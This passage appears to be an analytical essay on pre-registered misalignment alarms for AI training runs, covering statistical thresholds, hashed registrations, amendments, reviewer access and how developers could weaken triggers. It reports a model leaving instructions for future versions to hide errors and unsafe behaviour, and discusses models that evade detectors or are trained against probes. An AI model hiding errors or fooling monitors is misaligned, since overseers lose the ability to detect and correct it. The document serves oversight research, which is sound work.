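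The thresholds are based on the earlier example, in which a probe's average varies between sound runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that variation is normally distributed and each probe's difference stays roughly constant during a run, there is just under a 2% chance that any of the 20 probes in a sound run truly exceeds a margin of 0.31. Dividing another 2% among 800 tests gives each a p-value threshold of 0.000025, or a z-score of 4.06. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 0.032, so the confirmation threshold is 0.13 above the margin, at 0.44.

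A sound run would need about two confirmation tests on average, which is a small burden. But the test has only a 10% chance of confirming a true rise of 0.4 at a single checkpoint, so outsiders can also see from the registration which changes the trigger will probably miss.

The 0.1 is the least reliable number here, because the developer has to estimate it from a few sound runs. If the true value is 0.12, the chance that a sound run exceeds the margin rises from 2% to about 10%. The developer should register both the estimate and the method used to make it.

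### Freezing the record

A registration is useful only if others can tell when it has been changed. Gao used cryptographic hashes for this. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different code. Anyone who has the original hash can later check whether the file has changed.

Gao's procedure first fixes the target, the data splits and the rule for judging success. It then freezes and hashes the model and features, sets the thresholds using only calibration data, hashes them, and runs the test once. In the AgentDojo experiment, 25 of the 1,190 agent attempts on the test list failed to finish, and Gao kept them in the record instead of replacing them. A developer who could rerun failed attempts could keep doing so until the scores looked better.

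The procedure also prevented changes that were more tempting. Checks before the test suggested that adding activations to the text-based monitor would slightly worsen its ranking of cases, but Gao ran the declared test anyway. The test had fewer unsafe cases than the registered minimum, and Gao reported the shortfall rather than collecting more.

Gao made one change to the code after the test. The original code raised an alarm when a score equalled or exceeded the threshold, but the proof required the score to exceed it. Gao corrected this, disclosed the change and confirmed that it altered no decision, which is a good model for fixing errors in a binding trigger. If a correction does alter a decision, the developer should publish both results and follow the original rule until a reviewer accepts the new one.

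### Adding a signal nobody expected

The main objection to a fixed list is that it can only include problems someone has already thought of. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A developer with probes for lying and sabotage might not have had one for instructions to future versions. Similarly, OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature only by searching 2.1 million features, so nobody could have listed it beforehand.

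A developer can deal with much of this by allowing dated amendments. Suppose that staff notice a suspicious new signal at checkpoint 23:

1. They write down the signal, its reference, its threshold and the consequence, and date the entry.
2. They run the new detector on saved checkpoints from earlier sound runs, which gives them a reference.
3. They test the signal on sealed prompts that nobody used to find it, at checkpoint 23 and at every later checkpoint.
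4. They take the error rate for these tests from the 1% that the registration holds in reserve.

If each amendment can use half of the remaining reserve, the reserve never runs out. The first amendment gets 0.5%, which must cover 18 tests and harmless variation between runs. With the same assumptions and 1,000 prompts per test, the new signal would force a pause at about 0.40 above its reference. This is lower than the original probes' threshold of 0.44 because the amendment covers one signal and fewer checkpoints.

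The fresh test takes little time compared with training, and the developer can pause voluntarily while it waits. During a run, an amendment should be able to add a binding signal but not remove one or loosen a threshold. Reviewers should be able to propose amendments too, since otherwise a developer could use up most of the reserve on signals that will never fire.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. An amendment helps only if somebody notices the new problem, so misalignment that no detector picks up will escape both the original list and the amended one. But the objection applies at least as strongly to a developer with no list, whose staff could notice the same new signal but would have no rule about what to do with it.

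### How much to publish

If the developer publishes its registration, anyone can check whether it kept its commitment. However, someone who has the probes and the audit prompts can train a model to score well on them without fixing the misalignment. The developer may also do this accidentally, for example if the published prompts end up in the training data of its next model.

The developer's own training team is best placed to misuse the probes, so keeping them secret from the public doesn't solve the main problem. The registration should prohibit anyone from using a binding probe in the training objective or to select training data. The team that holds the sealed prompts should also be separate from the team that trains the model.

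A reasonable compromise is to publish everything about the rule except the detector files. Outsiders would see the tiers, the number of tests, the thresholds, the error budget, the consequences and the deadlines. The developer would give the probes and prompts to an outside reviewer and publish only their hashes. It should add a long random string to each file before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file and check the guess against the hash. Once the developer retires a set of probes, it can publish them in full.

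Keeping registrations secret creates an opportunity for fraud. A developer could hash 20 different registrations before a run and later reveal one that didn't require a pause. The reviewer should therefore accept only one registration per run and publish the date it arrived.

### How a developer could weaken the trigger

A developer can satisfy every formal requirement and still register a trigger that hardly ever fires, for example by leaving out the signals most likely to fire. If the developer tries 20 probes on an early checkpoint and registers only the ten that fire least often, the record will look complete. The reviewer should ask which detectors the developer considered and why it rejected some of them.

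A stronger check is to run the binding tests on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a demanding version, in which researchers who know all the detectors try to build a misaligned model that evades them. If they succeed, the detectors are inadequate, but failure is weak evidence of safety, because researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

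The choice of reference runs matters just as much. Suppose the developer has ten earlier sound runs and keeps only the five in which a probe scored highest. On average, this raises the probe's reference by 0.074. The stated confirmation threshold is still 0.44, but the chance of confirming a true rise of 0.5 falls from 97% to 33%. The registration should therefore use all the sound runs that meet a stated rule, because naming the reference runs before training starts doesn't prevent this selection if the developer has already seen their scores.

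A developer can also pad the family with irrelevant tests. At a 5% family-wise error rate, the Bonferroni threshold is a z-score of about 3.29 for 100 tests and 4.89 for 100,000. That increase lowers the chance of catching a true shift of 4 standard errors from 76% to 19%, even though the detectors that matter are the same. Padding is hard to challenge because running more tests sounds more thorough. Giving the binding probes their own fixed share of the error budget removes the incentive, because extra exploratory tests then don't affect the binding thresholds. Setting the threshold from the largest shuffled score protects against padding with near-copies of existing features, but not with unrelated ones.

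Finally, the developer could skip a checkpoint. An alarm is most useful just after a risky phase of training, but a vague schedule would let the developer save the model before that phase and not again until much later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. The hypothetical developer's registration therefore fixes the schedule in training steps and counts every missing score as a flag.

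### Retrying until no alarm sounds

After a pause, the developer will normally change something and train again. *Putting up Bumpers* builds its strategy around this loop. The developer audits the model several times during fine-tuning. If it finds warning signs, it looks for the likely cause, rewinds training as far as necessary and tries again. It continues until the model appears aligned or until repeated, similar failures force a change of plan.

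The danger is that a misaligned model needs to get through only once. Suppose that a detector catches a misaligned model 80% of the time, and that five independent attempts all produce misaligned models. The chance that at least one sets off no alarm is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

This is the multiple comparisons problem in reverse, because repeated testing increases the chance of a false pass instead of a false alarm. To keep the chance of a false pass at 20% over five attempts, the detector would have to have a 95.6% chance of catching a misaligned model on each attempt.

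Using several detectors helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. In this table, each detector catches 80% of misaligned models, every attempt produces a misaligned model, and a model passes only if no detector fires.

| Detectors | False pass in one attempt | At least one in 5 attempts | At least one in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 67% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
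| 3 | 0.8% | 4% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.03% | 6% |

*Putting up Bumpers* makes a similar claim without giving catch rates. It suggests that a developer with excellent versions of all the paper's proposed detectors could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without seriously undermining them. A developer with only two or three detectors and some bad luck could fail after a handful of attempts.

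The optimistic figures depend heavily on the detectors failing independently. A model that hides its aims well might evade all six for the same reason. If 1% of misaligned models can do this, the chance of at least one false pass is about 5% over five attempts and nearly 100% over 1,000, even if the detectors catch every other misaligned model.

Whether a pass on the fifth attempt is worth less than a pass on the first depends on what the developer knows about its training method. Suppose the method is known to produce misaligned models 10% of the time, and the detector also gives false alarms on 5% of sound models. A model that passes then has a 2.3% chance of being misaligned, whichever attempt it came from.

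In practice the developer doesn't know how good its method is, and four alarms in a row are strong evidence that it is bad. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the method works as just described and a 10% chance that it always produces a misaligned model. If the first attempt passes, the model has about a 5% chance of being misaligned. If four attempts set off alarms and the fifth passes with no real change to the method, that chance is about 98%. A report that mentions only the final pass would leave out the four alarms that account for this difference.

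The developer would try to fix the cause between attempts. In a LessWrong post, the researcher Matt MacDermott distinguishes training against a misalignment detector from validating against one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the detector's score, so it can easily produce a model that fools the detector. Validation only accepts or rejects finished models, so it selects much less strongly for models that fool the detector.

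A retry falls somewhere between validating with the probe and training against it. A developer who removes badly labelled training data because it is a plausible cause is still mostly validating. Trying 50 small changes and keeping the one with the lowest probe score is closer to training against the probe, though slower.

The developer should therefore register how many attempts it may make before someone outside the project decides whether to continue. Three seems reasonable for the hypothetical developer, because three confirmed alarms are unlikely to occur by chance when each run has at most a 5% risk of a false pause. Every report of a pass should include the number of earlier attempts. The developer should also keep at least one detector unused until an attempt has passed all the others.

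### What an outside reviewer needs

A reviewer who wants to verify that the developer followed its registration needs more than a summary of the results.

| What the reviewer needs | What it allows the reviewer to check |
|---|---|
| The registration, with hashes from before the run | Whether the developer changed a signal, threshold or reference |
| A log of all scores, missing ones included | Whether the developer left out an alarm |
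| Saved checkpoints, with access to their activations | Whether the scores came from the model |
| The probes, code and prompts | Whether the scores are correct |
| Data from all earlier sound runs | Whether the reference is fair |
| A log of attempts and restarts | How many models failed before one passed |
| Private conversations with staff | Whether anything is missing from the logs |
| The right to publish whether the developer met the trigger | Nothing further, but outsiders need the answer |

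A reviewer needs more than the stored scores to check the results. Gao published materials that let others recompute the reported results from the frozen scores, but not regenerate the activations or refit the monitors. A reviewer who had only the equivalent files could detect an arithmetic error but not invented scores. Recomputing the standard scores for the whole run would take 20,000 model responses (500 prompts at 40 checkpoints), so a reviewer with access to the checkpoints doesn't need to rely on a sample.

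Some of this access now exists. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces pilot projects with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can sample checkpoints and see the misalignment monitoring records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo gets selected checkpoints, records of interventions in training and the behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

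According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News reports that they will be able to query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. Querying a checkpoint returns text, whereas checking a probe requires the checkpoint's activations. Goodfire works with model internals, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

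*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff can examine selected alignment evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The same rule would be valuable for reviewers of a registered trigger, because it would make public any refusal to hand over a checkpoint.

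Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A trigger that operates during training always concerns an unreleased model, so under the same restriction the public might never learn that a developer had ignored an alarm. A reviewer should at least have the right to publish a yes or no on whether that happened, since the answer reveals almost nothing about the model.

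Limits on assessors' conversations with employees also matter, because employees are the most likely to know if someone quietly dropped a detector. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. One outside researcher complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

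Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it could delay the response to an alarm. The deadline for a pause should therefore run from the confirmation test, not from the reviewer's report.

The most serious gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had hoped for much broader access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

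A reviewer with a good registration would need to recompute 800 scores, rerun any confirmation tests and find out whether the developer paused when it had promised to. This is a far narrower job than investigating the Hugging Face attack, for which three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.
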